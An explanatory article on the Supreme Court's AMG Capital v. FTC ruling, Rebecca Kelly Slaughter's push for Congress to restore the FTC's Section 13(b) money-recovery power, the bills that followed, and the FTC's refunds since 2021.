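# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter on AMG Capital v. FTC and restoring the FTC's power to recover money under Section 13(b)

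## What power did the FTC lose in AMG Capital v. FTC, and why?

For about four decades, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to go straight to federal court and seek both an injunction, which is a court order to stop unlawful conduct, and an order to pay money. On 22 April 2021, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. FTC* that Section 13(b) supports only the injunction. The FTC thus lost the power to use Section 13(b) to seek equitable monetary relief, which is money that a court orders a wrongdoer to give up or give back, as distinct from a fine. The term covers restitution, which returns to victims what the wrongdoer took from them, and disgorgement, which makes the wrongdoer surrender the gains from unlawful conduct.

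Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, was the FTC's acting chair in the first half of 2021, and in that role she asked Congress to restore the power. President Trump removed her in March 2025, and she sued. The Supreme Court upheld the removal by six votes to three in June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

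### The routes to a remedy

Since its creation in 1914, the FTC has been able to try cases in-house. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices, and sets up the agency's own proceedings. The commissioners issue a complaint when they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. An administrative law judge at the agency then holds a trial-like hearing and recommends either dismissal or an order to cease and desist. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, and the company can then go to a federal court of appeals. A company can instead settle by accepting a binding consent order. It admits no liability and gives up judicial review (FTC, 2025).

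This procedure ends in an order governing the company's future conduct. If the company later breaks the order, a court can impose a civil penalty (a fine paid to the government) for each violation. To get refunds for the conduct that started the case, the FTC has to bring a second case in federal court.

Section 19, which Congress added in 1975, governs that second case. It lets the FTC sue in two situations. The first is when someone has violated one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The second is when a company is already under a final cease and desist order, but then the FTC must also satisfy the court that a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have recognized the practice as "dishonest or fraudulent". This test is objective, so the agency need not prove what the seller actually knew, but a misleading claim that a reasonable seller might have made in good faith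 doesn't meet it.

Under Section 19, the FTC must also sue within three years of the violation. If it started administrative proceedings within those three years, it has until one year after the resulting order becomes final. A court that finds for the agency can order refunds, the return of property, damages or the undoing of contracts, but not punitive damages. Section 19 applies only to unfair or deceptive practices, not to unfair methods of competition, which are the antitrust half of Section 5.

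The FTC makes the rules needed for the first kind of Section 19 suit under Section 18, also enacted in 1975. Before starting a rulemaking, it needs reason to believe that a practice is "prevalent". It must then define the practice "with specificity" and offer informal hearings where interested parties have limited rights to cross-examine. Once a rule exists, enforcement is much easier. Violators owe redress whatever their state of mind, and they also owe civil penalties if they knew, or objectively should have known, that the rule prohibited what they did.

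Section 13(b) is two years older than both. Congress passed it in 1973 so that the FTC could go to court at once against anyone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and could preserve the status quo while its in-house case proceeded. A proviso at the end of a long paragraph about temporary orders allows the Commission, "in proper cases", to seek, and the court to issue, "a permanent injunction". The proviso doesn't require an administrative case first, and it has no three-year limit or test of dishonesty. The dispute in *AMG* was about whether the words "permanent injunction" allowed the FTC to recover money.

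### How refunds got into Section 13(b), and how two courts took them out

FTC lawyers began asking courts for consumer redress under Section 13(b) in the late 1970s, and judges agreed to it. They reasoned from traditional equity law that a court that can issue an injunction can also grant whatever further relief complete justice requires, including repayment. Among the federal appeals courts, the Ninth Circuit had a precedent along these lines by 1982, and the Seventh Circuit adopted the reading in 1989 in *FTC v. Amy Travel Service*. Bill MacLeod, who led that prosecution as an FTC bureau director, remembered little doubt at the time that the power existed, according to Kelley Drye's *The 7th Circuit Rejects Restitution as a Remedy under Section 13(b)*.

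Counts of the courts that adopted this view differ slightly. The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2021), written testimony to a House subcommittee, counted seven of the twelve courts of appeals. The Congressional Research Service's *Will the FTC Need to Rethink its Enforcement Playbook (Part II)* (2019) counted eight, not including the Seventh Circuit. For decades, no court held the opposite.

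With that support the FTC moved most of its consumer protection work from its own tribunal to federal court. In fiscal year 2019 it filed 49 complaints in federal court and issued 21 new administrative complaints. That year it also obtained 81 permanent injunctions and orders in federal court, worth $723.2 million in redress or disgorgement. The agency was slower and more cautious in antitrust cases, where it first sought money under Section 13(b) in the late 1990s. In 2003 it promised to do so only in "exceptional cases" with a clear violation, but it withdrew that promise in 2012.

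In *FTC v. Credit Bureau Center, LLC* (2019), the Seventh Circuit became the first appeals court to reject the view that Section 13(b) allows restitution. Michael Brown's websites offered a "free credit report and score" and, in much smaller type, signed the customer up for a membership at $29.94 a month. The contractor who brought him the most customers advertised rental homes on Craigslist that did not exist. A fake landlord told applicants to get their score from one of Brown's sites and then stopped answering. The trial judge ordered Brown to pay about $5.26 million in restitution. Judge Diane Sykes, writing for the Seventh Circuit, upheld his liability and the injunction but vacated the restitution. She overruled *Amy Travel*, calling its interpretation "starkly atextual".

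Sykes drew attention to an odd consequence of the old reading. Section 13(b) applies only where a violation is under way or about to happen. If it also allowed restitution, the FTC's ability to recover money for past conduct would depend on whether the defendant was still misbehaving or about to start again. A swindler who had stopped for good could keep everything. That makes little sense as a refund scheme, and perfectly good sense as a scheme for injunctions. (The FTC did later obtain restitution in the case through Section 19, although, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Seventh Circuit holds FTC Act does not allow disgorgement to U.S. Treasury* (2023) reported, the court would not let it send the leftover money to the Treasury.)

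A year later the Third Circuit took the same position in a case with far more money at stake. The FTC had accused the drug company AbbVie and its co-defendants of filing baseless patent suits to keep generic rivals of AndroGel, a testosterone treatment, off the market. The trial court ordered them to disgorge $448 million, which the FTC described as its largest monetary award ever in a litigated antitrust case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Third Circuit rules FTC cannot obtain disgorgement under FTC Act Section 13(b)* (2020). The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. AbbVie Inc* (2020) agreed that one of the two patent suits was a sham and that the defendants had monopoly power, but reversed the $448 million award. Because it also upheld the trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction, the FTC was left with no remedy on the monopolization claim it had proved.

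### Scott Tucker's loans

The case that settled the matter involved Scott Tucker, who controlled several companies that made short-term payday loans online. A customer who borrowed $300 would think from the terms that a single payment of $390 would clear the debt. But under the fine print, the loan renewed automatically unless the customer opted out, and a customer who missed this could end up paying $975. Between 2008 and 2012, the companies made more than 5 million such loans and took over $1.3 billion in deceptive charges.

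The FTC sued in federal court under Section 13(b) in 2012, without bringing an administrative case. The trial judge granted summary judgment, issued an injunction and ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The agency was to use the money first for direct refunds, then for other relief connected to the lending, and to deposit the rest in the Treasury as disgorgement.

In December 2018 the Ninth Circuit affirmed the whole order in *FTC v. AMG Capital Management, LLC* (2018), as its precedents required. Judge O'Scannlain wrote a separate opinion, which Judge Bea joined, urging the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider those precedents. Two of the three judges who approved the $1.27 billion therefore doubted that the law allowed it.

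In July 2020 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Tucker's appeal together with the FTC's own appeal in the Credit Bureau Center case, but it later separated the two and heard only Tucker's. After he won, the Ninth Circuit reversed the monetary award in June 2021 (*FTC v. AMG Capital Management, LLC*), though no judge at any stage had found the loans honest.

### Breyer's reading of the statute

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Court, began with the word "injunction." An injunction typically prevents ongoing or future harm, while restitution typically makes up for harm already done. He did not claim that this distinction decided the case, because the Court had sometimes read similar language to let courts award money.

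So Breyer looked at the surrounding text. Section 13(b) lets the FTC sue someone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law; Congress did not write "has violated". Most of the section deals with temporary restraining orders, preliminary injunctions and what happens while an administrative complaint is pending. The permanent injunction appears only in a proviso at the end. Breyer accepted that the proviso might let the FTC skip its in-house proceedings when it wants only an injunction. But he wrote that letting it skip them and collect money too "would allow a small statutory tail to wag a very large dog".

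The Court then looked at the rest of the Act, where Congress had said so when it wanted courts to award money or broad equitable relief. Section 19 mentions the "refund of money or return of property", and the part of Section 5 on violations of final orders mentions "other and further equitable relief". Section 13(b) has no such phrase, although Congress enacted it in the same legislation as the Section 5 wording and only two years before Section 19.

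The most important argument, though, is that the FTC's reading of Section 13(b) would leave little use for Section 19. Suppose a seller has misled customers for six years and is still doing so. Under Section 19, the FTC must win an administrative case, wait out the appeals, sue again, and show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest. It will probably have to give up on the earliest sales. On the FTC's reading of Section 13(b), a single lawsuit could recover money for all six years without those steps. An agency with that choice would hardly ever use Section 19, and the 2019 caseload suggests that the FTC seldom did. Breyer thought it "highly unlikely" that Congress would have written careful conditions for refunds in 1975 if it had already authorized the same refunds in 1973, without conditions and without mentioning them. He also cited a history of the period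 by D. FitzGerald, who wrote that in the mid-1970s "no one imagined" Section 13(b) would become important to consumer protection.

Justice Breyer read the provisions as a coherent scheme in which the FTC uses Section 13(b) to stop conduct and Section 5 followed by Section 19 to get money back.

### The FTC's five arguments

The FTC's strongest support came from two old decisions. In *Porter v. Warner Holding* (1946), the Court had allowed restitution under a price-control statute that authorized injunctions and "other" orders. In *Mitchell v. Robert DeMario Jewelry* (1960), it had allowed lost wages under a labor statute that let courts "restrain violations". The FTC took these cases to mean that the power to enjoin includes the power to make a wrongdoer return money. Breyer answered that neither case set a universal rule, and that in each one the justices had first checked the rest of the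 statute for signs that Congress wanted to limit the courts. He preferred a newer decision, *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), in which the Court refused to award past cleanup costs under a hazardous-waste law because that law already had detailed provisions for recovering money elsewhere.

The outcome depends heavily on whether a judge starts from *Porter* or *Meghrig*. Under *Porter*, a judge assumes that money is available unless there is evidence that Congress ruled it out. *Meghrig* makes that assumption much harder to sustain when Congress has set up a detailed remedy in another section. Judges who adopted the refund reading in the 1980s did not have *Meghrig*, and Sykes gave it as her main reason for abandoning *Amy Travel*. The later precedent helps explain why a view that most appeals courts had shared could lose unanimously.

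The FTC also argued that Congress had created two ways to enforce the law, one through the agency and one through the courts, and had let the agency choose between them. Breyer replied that this did not explain the conditions in Section 19. He could not believe that Congress meant in 1975 to enact "a more onerous alternative" to a power the agency already had.

The FTC also argued that the saving clauses at the end of Section 19 preserved its power to obtain refunds under Section 13(b). Under those clauses, Section 19's remedies add to any others and leave the Commission's other authority intact. Breyer answered that such clauses preserve only powers that already exist, and the question was whether Section 13(b) had ever granted this one.

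The fourth argument was that Congress had known about the refund cases and twice amended the Act without overriding them. In 1994 it changed the rules on where the FTC could sue under Section 13(b), whom it could add as a party and how it could serve papers. In 2006 it extended the Act to certain conduct in foreign commerce and listed "restitution" among the available remedies. Breyer found that neither amendment addressed the words "permanent injunction". The first dealt with procedure, and the second's mention of restitution was already accurate because the FTC could get restitution through its administrative process.

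The 1994 question is closer than that suggests. Five days after the ruling, Slaughter presented testimony for the Commission that quoted the Senate committee's report on the 1994 bill. The committee had written that the agency could go to court under Section 13 and was "also able to obtain consumer redress". So at least some senators knew how the FTC was using the provision and had no complaint. But a committee's description of current practice is not enacted text, and under the Court's rule, isolated amendments are weak evidence that Congress approves of everything it left alone.

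Finally, the FTC and its supporters, including a group of states led by Illinois, argued on policy grounds that it was wrong to order violators to stop but let them keep the profits. They pointed to the billions of dollars that Section 13(b) suits had returned to consumers. Breyer did not dispute any of this, but he wrote that the Court was not deciding whether it was desirable for the agency to replace its administrative procedure with Section 13(b). He said the FTC could still use Sections 5 and 19 to win restitution for consumers, though he did not say what would replace awards in antitrust cases like the one against AbbVie. If the Commission found those powers "too cumbersome or otherwise inadequate", it was free to ask Congress for more, as it had already done in 2020.

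## What did Slaughter ask Congress to do, and how did Congress respond?

### Eight days in April 2021

Slaughter began asking Congress to act before the Supreme Court ruled. In October 2020, all five FTC commissioners, Republicans and Democrats, signed a letter urging Congress to confirm that Section 13(b) covered refunds. On 20 April 2021, Slaughter repeated the request to the Senate Commerce Committee, warning in her *Opening Statement of Acting Chairwoman Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2021) that "redress for consumers will dry up" if Congress did not act quickly.

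In joint written testimony for the same hearing, the FTC reported that defendants were already dragging out lawsuits in the hope that the Court would spare them from paying. Some would not discuss a settlement unless the agency first gave up its claims for money. One company, Nerium, had sued the FTC in Illinois, where the Seventh Circuit had already ruled out refunds under Section 13(b), but a judge dismissed the suit.

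Slaughter also made broader requests in her own name. She wanted the FTC to have more power to seek civil penalties, because a company that breaks Section 5 for the first time usually owes none. Congress had made an exception for COVID-19 scams in December 2020, and the FTC had just brought its first case under it. Because civil penalties go to the Treasury, she also asked for a consumer redress fund, which could use money from one case to pay victims in another where the defendant had none left. Finally, she wanted the FTC to litigate its own civil penalty cases, which it normally has to offer to the Justice Department first. A House subcommittee considered bills on penalties and independent litigation that July, in the hearing published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Transforming the FTC* (2023).

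In a statement that the FTC published on 22 April, the day of the ruling, Slaughter said the justices had "ruled in favor of scam artists and dishonest corporations". Representative Kelly Armstrong, a Republican from North Dakota, later complained that such rhetoric villainized an institution for reading a statute correctly. He had a point, because although Scott Tucker certainly gained from the ruling, the Court had decided only what the statute allowed. Slaughter acknowledged as much five days after the ruling, when she told a House subcommittee that the opinion had left the policy questions to Congress.

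At that House hearing, on 27 April, Slaughter delivered written testimony setting out the views of the Commission, which then consisted of herself, her fellow Democrat Rohit Chopra, and the Republicans Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson. In it, the FTC asked Congress to restore refunds and welcomed a bill that would do so, but took no position on whether refunds should depend on proof of fraud or how many years back they should reach. Slaughter spoke for herself in her opening remarks and her answers over the next two hours, and urged members to pass the bill quickly. The transcript appears in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Consumer Protection and Recovery Act* (2022).

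### The case for restoring refunds

Slaughter and her allies cited $11.2 billion more than any other figure. It was the amount that Section 13(b) cases had returned to consumers in the previous five years. When members of Congress asked how much consumers could lose over the next five years, she said the previous five were the best guide, and later suggested that the losses would probably be higher.

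That forecast is doubtful because it assumes another settlement the size of Volkswagen's every five years. Slaughter also told the subcommittee that the settlement with Volkswagen, which had sold 550,000 "clean diesel" cars with deceptive marketing, returned $9.5 billion. The past total of $11.2 billion almost certainly includes that money, which leaves about $1.7 billion from all other cases, or roughly $340 million a year. The subcommittee's chair, Jan Schakowsky, gave a figure consistent with this, just over $1 billion since 2018, spread among 6.8 million people.

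Her estimate of the immediate loss had better support. The FTC had 24 cases in federal court that relied entirely on Section 13(b) for money, with about $2.4 billion at stake. Armstrong had read that some 75 pending cases involved Section 13(b). Slaughter thought the difference might come from the date of the count, or from cases where the agency could also use another law.

She also appealed to four decades of practice under presidents of both parties. This had not persuaded the Court, but legislators can reasonably consider how a power worked before deciding whether to grant it. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau whom the Republicans had invited, read the same history differently. He said the program began in 1981 with outright fraud, and the appeals courts approved it in fraud cases. The agency later extended it to antitrust and to disputes about the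 scientific support for advertising claims. Eight years earlier, Beales had co-written an article warning that this expansion could put the fraud program at risk. If he is right, the long record is better support for recovering money in fraud cases than in the full range of cases the FTC was bringing by 2021.

The Commission's testimony also argued that Congress had ratified the refund power in 1994, although the Court had rejected that argument five days earlier. Congress hardly needed the argument, since it could grant the power in 2021 regardless of what earlier Congresses had meant.

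Slaughter's simplest argument was that companies shouldn't keep the profits of breaking the law, as AbbVie could after the award against it was reversed. Refunds are a fairly mild deterrent, because a company that repays everything it took is roughly back where it started, and it may never get caught. But if the worst outcome for a first offense is an order to stop, a company can plan to break the law, obey the order when it comes, and still profit. Slaughter added that honest competitors lose business in the meantime.

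### Would Section 19 do instead?

The Court had pointed to Section 19 as the proper route to refunds, and Slaughter spent much of the hearing explaining why she thought it inadequate. She said a fully litigated administrative order would take perhaps three to five years, and the whole process, including the later lawsuit for refunds, had taken seven to twelve years or more. By then the agency would struggle to find the victims. The three-year time limit also gave companies a reason to stall investigations and pushed the agency to file before it had finished investigating. The agency could not use Section 19 in antitrust cases.

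Beales agreed with Slaughter about fraud. A swindler will spend or hide the money unless a court freezes it at the start, so the FTC would need three proceedings: one for the freeze, an administrative case to establish the violation, and another lawsuit to collect. He expected judges to refuse to freeze money for a case they would not decide. Ted Mermin, who directs a consumer law center at Berkeley, said this was already happening. The day after the ruling, a judge in Arizona had suggested he would lift a freeze on an alleged pyramid scheme because the freeze was meant to preserve money for refunds.

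Beales thought Section 19 worked well enough for established companies, since they rarely disappear with the money and usually settle. He argued that Volkswagen would still have paid under a consent agreement that cited a different section of the law. Slaughter had told the subcommittee earlier that day that, under Section 19, the agency would still have been litigating against Volkswagen in 2021. Mermin answered that a company has little reason to settle for money the agency can't win in court.

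Beales is right that the FTC could have threatened Volkswagen with Section 19, because the deception was so plainly dishonest. But the threat would have been weaker, since Volkswagen's lawyers would have known that the agency needed two cases to collect and might not be able to recover money from sales more than three years old.

### Companies that have already stopped

The Commission also wanted Congress to fix a problem with its power to seek injunctions. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the agency had accused a drug company of abusing a petition process at the Food and Drug Administration to delay generic competition. The Third Circuit held that the FTC can sue under Section 13(b) only if a violation is under way or "impending" when it files the case. The same court repeated this in its 2020 AbbVie decision, in a passage that did not affect the outcome. Facebook cited both decisions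 when it asked a judge to dismiss the FTC's antitrust suit against it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether a defendant could now escape the suit by stopping its conduct after the FTC had sued. Under the Third Circuit's rule that would be too late, because the rule depends on the situation on the day of filing, but stopping shortly before then might work. The FTC wrote that companies under investigation now routinely claimed immunity because they had stopped, even when they had done so only after learning of the investigation.

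The rule is firmly based on the words "is violating, or is about to violate", which Breyer also relied on. Its effect is more serious when combined with *AMG*, because a company that stops in time and shows no sign of starting again can avoid both a refund order and an injunction under Section 13(b). The FTC would then have to begin with its in-house procedure.

### What H.R. 2668 would have changed

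Representative Tony Cárdenas, a California Democrat, had introduced H.R. 2668, the *Consumer Protection and Recovery Act* (2021), on 20 April, two days before the ruling. It addressed both problems. The text that the House eventually passed, printed in the Congressional Record's *Consumer Protection and Recovery Act* (2021), would have made these changes:

- The FTC could sue anyone who "has violated" the law, as well as current and imminent violators.
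- A court could order restitution, refunds, the return of property, the undoing or rewriting of contracts, and disgorgement. It would subtract restitution from disgorgement so that a company did not pay the same money twice.
- A court could not order this relief for violations more than ten years before the suit. Time that an individual defendant spent outside the United States would not count.
- The new rules would apply to pending cases as well as future ones.

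The bill covered every law the FTC enforces, including the ban on unfair methods of competition. It did not require the agency to show that a defendant had acted dishonestly.

Slaughter told the subcommittee that the bill did what the commissioners had asked for and nothing more. Section 13(b) had never had a time limit, so the bill's ten-year limit, which she called a "fair compromise", made it narrower than the old practice. The bill was arguably broader in its treatment of past conduct. The Commission had described its traditional power as reaching conduct that had stopped but was reasonably likely to resume. When Trahan asked, Slaughter confirmed that the bill would let the FTC seek refunds for past conduct without showing that it would happen again.

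Armstrong objected at the hearing that the draft did not clearly address pending cases. Courts presume that a new law doesn't apply retroactively unless Congress says so, and he thought it unfair to leave the question to them. The final text covered pending cases, which would have protected the 24 cases Slaughter was worried about. An earlier proposal from Roger Wicker, a Republican senator, would have covered only new cases, according to Kelley Drye's *Congressional Democrats Sound the Alarm, Rally In an Effort to Restore Pre-AMG*.

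### The objections

Republicans on the subcommittee said they too wanted victims to get their money back, but they wanted "guardrails". Beales proposed the most important one. He would keep Section 13(b)'s single federal lawsuit but let the FTC recover money only for conduct that met Section 19's test of dishonesty or fraud.

His reason was that the FTC Act is deliberately vague. When he ran the consumer protection bureau, the agency took the then-novel position that careless data security could be illegal. He thought it would have been wrong to impose heavy monetary sanctions on companies for failing to foresee that. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had a similar worry about fast-moving fields such as artificial intelligence, where he feared that unpredictable fines would discourage innovation. (H.R. 2668 did not authorize fines, but a company facing a large disgorgement order might not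 find the distinction comforting.)

Beales also criticized how the FTC calculated what a company owed. If a cereal already sells $100 million a year and a misleading health claim raises that to $110 million, the harm is roughly the extra $10 million, plus whatever the claim added to the price everyone paid. In the negotiations Beales had seen, the agency started by demanding all the revenue. That makes sense for a fake cure that nobody would otherwise have bought, but it overstates the harm from the cereal claim many times over. Companies facing that risk may withhold useful information. His example of such information was the National Cancer Institute's advice on fiber, which Kellogg's promoted in 1984 advertisements for All-Bran, when federal food rules prohibited such claims.

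Anna Laitin of Consumer Reports answered that it would be hard to decide what counts as fraud, especially for technology companies. "Are they being fraudulent, or are they just lying to their customers?" she asked. She preferred to let courts decide when refunds were appropriate. Slaughter addressed due process, saying that the commissioners have to vote for each case, a federal judge has to approve any award, and the remedy has to be fair to both sides. Mermin distrusted crediting companies for the value of what they sold. He said a seller of a worthless supplement could ship oatmeal instead and ask for a discount on the refund.

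Beales's complaint about total revenue seems to me the stronger of his two points, but a fraud test is a blunt way to deal with it.

A court can measure harm more carefully without first asking whether the seller was dishonest. A dishonesty test would also exclude cases where the harm is real but the dishonesty is hard to show. It fits antitrust badly, because a monopolist can overcharge people without deceiving anyone. Beales answered that private class actions usually follow a government antitrust win and can recover the money. Mermin replied that arbitration clauses and limits on class actions had eliminated much private litigation.

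Business groups raised the same themes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent letters about the proposals to the House and Senate. Wicker had handed Slaughter one of them, and she told the House subcommittee that she objected to many of its arguments. The law firm Kelley Drye asked why Section 19 was not good enough when a company and the FTC honestly disagreed about the evidence for a claim. Some business organizations supported the bill, however, as did a bipartisan group of 28 state attorneys general.

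The other main objection was to the time limit. Gus Bilirakis of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed five years, with extra time for intentionally deceptive or fraudulent conduct. He argued that evidence goes stale and that a longer period would raise insurance costs for small businesses. He also said on the House floor that he would accept somewhat more than five years. Given that flexibility and the exception for fraud, the two sides were not very far apart on time. The harder disagreement was over whether a company that had not been dishonest should have to pay at all.

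### From the House vote to the 2026 bills

Bilirakis's amendment won some bipartisan support in committee but failed, and the Rules Committee did not allow a floor vote on it. Republicans also complained that Democrats had invited Slaughter but no other commissioner to the April hearing, and had passed up the chance to pair the bill with a national privacy law. On 20 July 2021, the House passed H.R. 2668 by 221 votes to 205. Matt Gaetz of Florida and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey were the only Republicans to vote for it, and no Democrat voted against it. The Senate received the bill the next day but never passed it.

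Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced her own version in May 2022. It also covered past conduct and antitrust, and it added a requirement that a judge find the relief "in the public interest". Kelley Drye objected that the bill would let the agency demand a decade of revenue. The committee split 14–14 along party lines on 11 May, the date given in EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 13(b) FTC Authority Restoration Bill* (2022). Because of the tie, the bill needed a further procedural step to reach the floor, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill to Restore FTC Authority to Return Money to Victims* (2022). The bill did not become law.

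This was a retreat from earlier agreement on a Section 13(b) fix. Wicker and another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, had included one in their 2020 privacy bill. By 2022, Republicans could also argue that the FTC was managing without a fix. In *Senate Commerce Committee Chair Pushes One-Sided 13(b) Fix*, Kelley Drye predicted they would ask why the agency needed new legislation when it was finding so many other ways to pursue money.

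Schakowsky and Cárdenas reintroduced the House bill in September 2024 as the *Consumer Protection and Recovery Act* (2024). Cantwell tried a third time on 15 April 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Protection Remedies Act of 2026* (2026). The bill keeps the ten-year limit and the public-interest requirement and still has no fraud test. Like Wicker's proposal, it would apply only to cases that begin after it becomes law, so it would not revive claims the FTC lost because of *AMG*. Schakowsky introduced another House bill, the *Consumer Protection and Recovery Act* (2026), on 30 July 2026. Both 2026 bills went to committee, and neither had a Republican among its original sponsors.

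## How has the FTC recovered money since, and was her warning right?

Refunds fell after the ruling but did not stop. The FTC counted about $483 million in refunds from its cases in 2020 and $472 million in 2021, then between $324 million and $392 million in each of the next three years. The forecast Slaughter gave the Senate in her own name was therefore too bleak. The agency was later more careful, writing in its refund report for 2021 that it expected payments to be "far less" once it had distributed the money from cases resolved before *AMG*.

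### The refund totals

The FTC publishes two useful series on the money it recovers. One counts refunds by calendar year, including those that defendants or other agencies pay out. The other, in the FTC's *Annual Performance Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, counts by fiscal year (October to September) and also includes money forwarded to the Treasury.

| Year | Refunds (calendar year) | Refunds plus money sent to the Treasury (fiscal year) |
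|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $483 million | – |
| 2021 | $472 million | $562.1 million |
| 2022 | $392 million | $639.8 million |
| 2023 | $324 million | $623.6 million |
| 2024 | $337.3 million | $340.8 million |
| 2025 | – | $353.9 million |

Average refunds in 2022–24 were about a quarter lower than in 2020–21. The second series held up through 2023 and then dropped by more than 40 percent. Even so, the 2025 figure was more than five times the agency's target of only $65 million for that year.

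These totals are a poor test of the ruling for the first few years, because refunds arrive long after the cases that produce them. Every refund in the 2021 report came from a case resolved before *AMG*. According to the FTC, its largest new payout of 2022 was $149 million to people who had joined AdvoCare, an alleged pyramid scheme that settled in 2019. The lag hasn't shortened since. The FTC filed a complaint against Leader Automotive, a car dealership group, in December 2024 and mailed $19.6 million in checks two years later, as EconoTimes' *FTC Sends More Than $19.6 Million to Consumers in Leader Automotive Case* reported.

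A few big cases also dominate the refund totals, so there is no stable baseline from before *AMG* to compare with. Between July 2016 and June 2017, the FTC counted $6.4 billion in refunds, more than $6 billion of it from Volkswagen. In the following twelve months, the FTC itself mailed out $122 million. That narrower measure was higher in 2024, when the agency sent $280.7 million directly, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Lawsuits Resulted in $337 Million in Refunds in 2024*.

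The 2024 payments are the most informative because much of the money by then came from newer cases. The FTC sent first payments totaling $315 million in 33 cases that year. About three-quarters of that came from cases against Benefytt, which sold health plans; Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*; and Opendoor, which buys homes online. All three companies settled in 2022, after *AMG*.

New court orders give an earlier signal than checks in the mail. In fiscal 2025 the FTC obtained 49 federal court orders in consumer protection cases, worth more than $1.8 billion in redress or disgorgement, compared with 81 orders worth $723.2 million in fiscal 2019. But a single settlement with Amazon supplied $1.5 billion of the 2025 amount. Without it, the total is roughly $300 million. (A strict comparison would take the largest case out of 2019 as well.)

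### Subscriptions, telemarketing and Amazon Prime

The Amazon money came through Section 19, which *AMG* did not change. That section still allows refunds in a single lawsuit when a company breaks an FTC rule or a statute that Congress treats as one. The most productive of these statutes has been the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. It covers online sales in which the seller keeps charging until the customer cancels. The seller must disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent, and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

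The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and had knowingly made cancellation difficult. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion is a civil penalty and $1.5 billion is for refunds. The refunds alone exceed the total that FTC cases returned to consumers from 2022 through 2024. Fiscal 2025 ended a few days after the settlement, so few of the refunds can have reached customers by then, and refund totals for later years should jump.

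The FTC had already used ROSCA to get money from the phone company Vonage, which had charged people fees when they tried to cancel. The $99.4 million from that case made up most of the $137.7 million that the FTC itself sent out in 2023, according to PYMNTS. The FTC can also use the Telemarketing Sales Rule to recover money in cases about sales calls. It can add a claim under that rule to a Section 5 claim, as it did against Accelerated Debt Settlement in a case that the FTC's *Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists among its pending redress cases.

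This route works only when a company has broken a rule. A company that makes a false claim about a product sold in a shop, with no subscription or sales call, may violate Section 5 without breaking any rule. The FTC can write more rules, and one on hidden fees for live-event tickets and short-term lodging took effect in May 2025. In March 2026 the agency asked for comments on another, for rental housing. Rulemaking is slow and can fail. The FTC issued a rule on car dealers' prices and add-ons in December 2023, and the Fifth Circuit struck it down thirteen months later because the agency had skipped a preliminary notice.

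### Warnings and in-house cases

Another substitute is civil penalties. If the FTC has won a litigated order declaring a practice unfair or deceptive, it can seek these fines from any other company that engages in the practice knowing it is unlawful. To establish that knowledge, the agency sends companies a "notice of penalty offenses" describing its earlier decisions. It mailed these notices to hundreds of companies starting in October 2021.

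WealthPress, which sold stock-trading advice, had received a Notice of Penalty Offenses from the FTC. In January 2023 it agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty and about $1.2 million in refunds. The refunds were possible because the company had also allegedly violated the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). A notice alone doesn't let the FTC recover money for customers. It also doesn't cover practices the FTC has never condemned in a litigated case, so it is weakest against new business models.

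The Supreme Court had recommended a different route, in which the FTC first obtains an administrative order and then sues under Section 19. The FTC has not moved its caseload to that route. It issued nine new administrative complaints in consumer protection cases in fiscal 2025, down from 21 in 2019, and its eleven final administrative orders brought in $8.1 million. The route covers any unfair or deceptive practice that also meets Section 19's test of dishonesty, but it doesn't cover antitrust violations or most older conduct.

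Corpay's case shows how long recovery can take. The FTC sued the company, then called FleetCor, in 2019 over hidden fees charged to fuel-card customers, mostly small businesses. After *AMG* ruled out refunds in that lawsuit, the agency opened an in-house case in August 2021 to keep open the option of recovering money under Section 19. Meanwhile, it won the federal case without a trial, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed in 2026. That September, seven years after the first complaint, Corpay agreed to pay $100 million (Zulovich, 2026, *Corpay settles with FTC for $100M over 7-year-old allegations*). The FTC alleged that customers had paid hundreds of millions in such fees (Manins, 2026, *Atlanta's Corpay to settle hidden fees lawsuit for $100M*).

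### Help from the states

State consumer protection laws often allow restitution for a first violation, so the FTC can sue alongside a state attorney general and recover money under the state's law. It joined Maryland in suing Lindsay Automotive Group, whose dealerships allegedly advertised low prices and then charged more, often for add-ons that buyers had not agreed to. Under an April 2026 settlement, Lindsay must refund customers and pay Maryland a $3.1 million penalty. The refund amount had not been set, but more than $75 million in charges may qualify, according to Culhane in *FTC, Maryland AG Reach Settlement With Lindsay Automotive Group*.

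The order lets customers claim money only if they bought or leased at Lindsay's Maryland dealership, or if they were Maryland residents who went to its Virginia ones. A Virginia resident who bought the same car at one of those Virginia dealerships gets nothing, even after seeing the same advertisement. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, explained why in his *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026). He wrote that the Court had read Section 13(b) correctly and that the agency generally has no authority to get money back for Section 5 violations, however egregious. He asked Congress to grant that authority.

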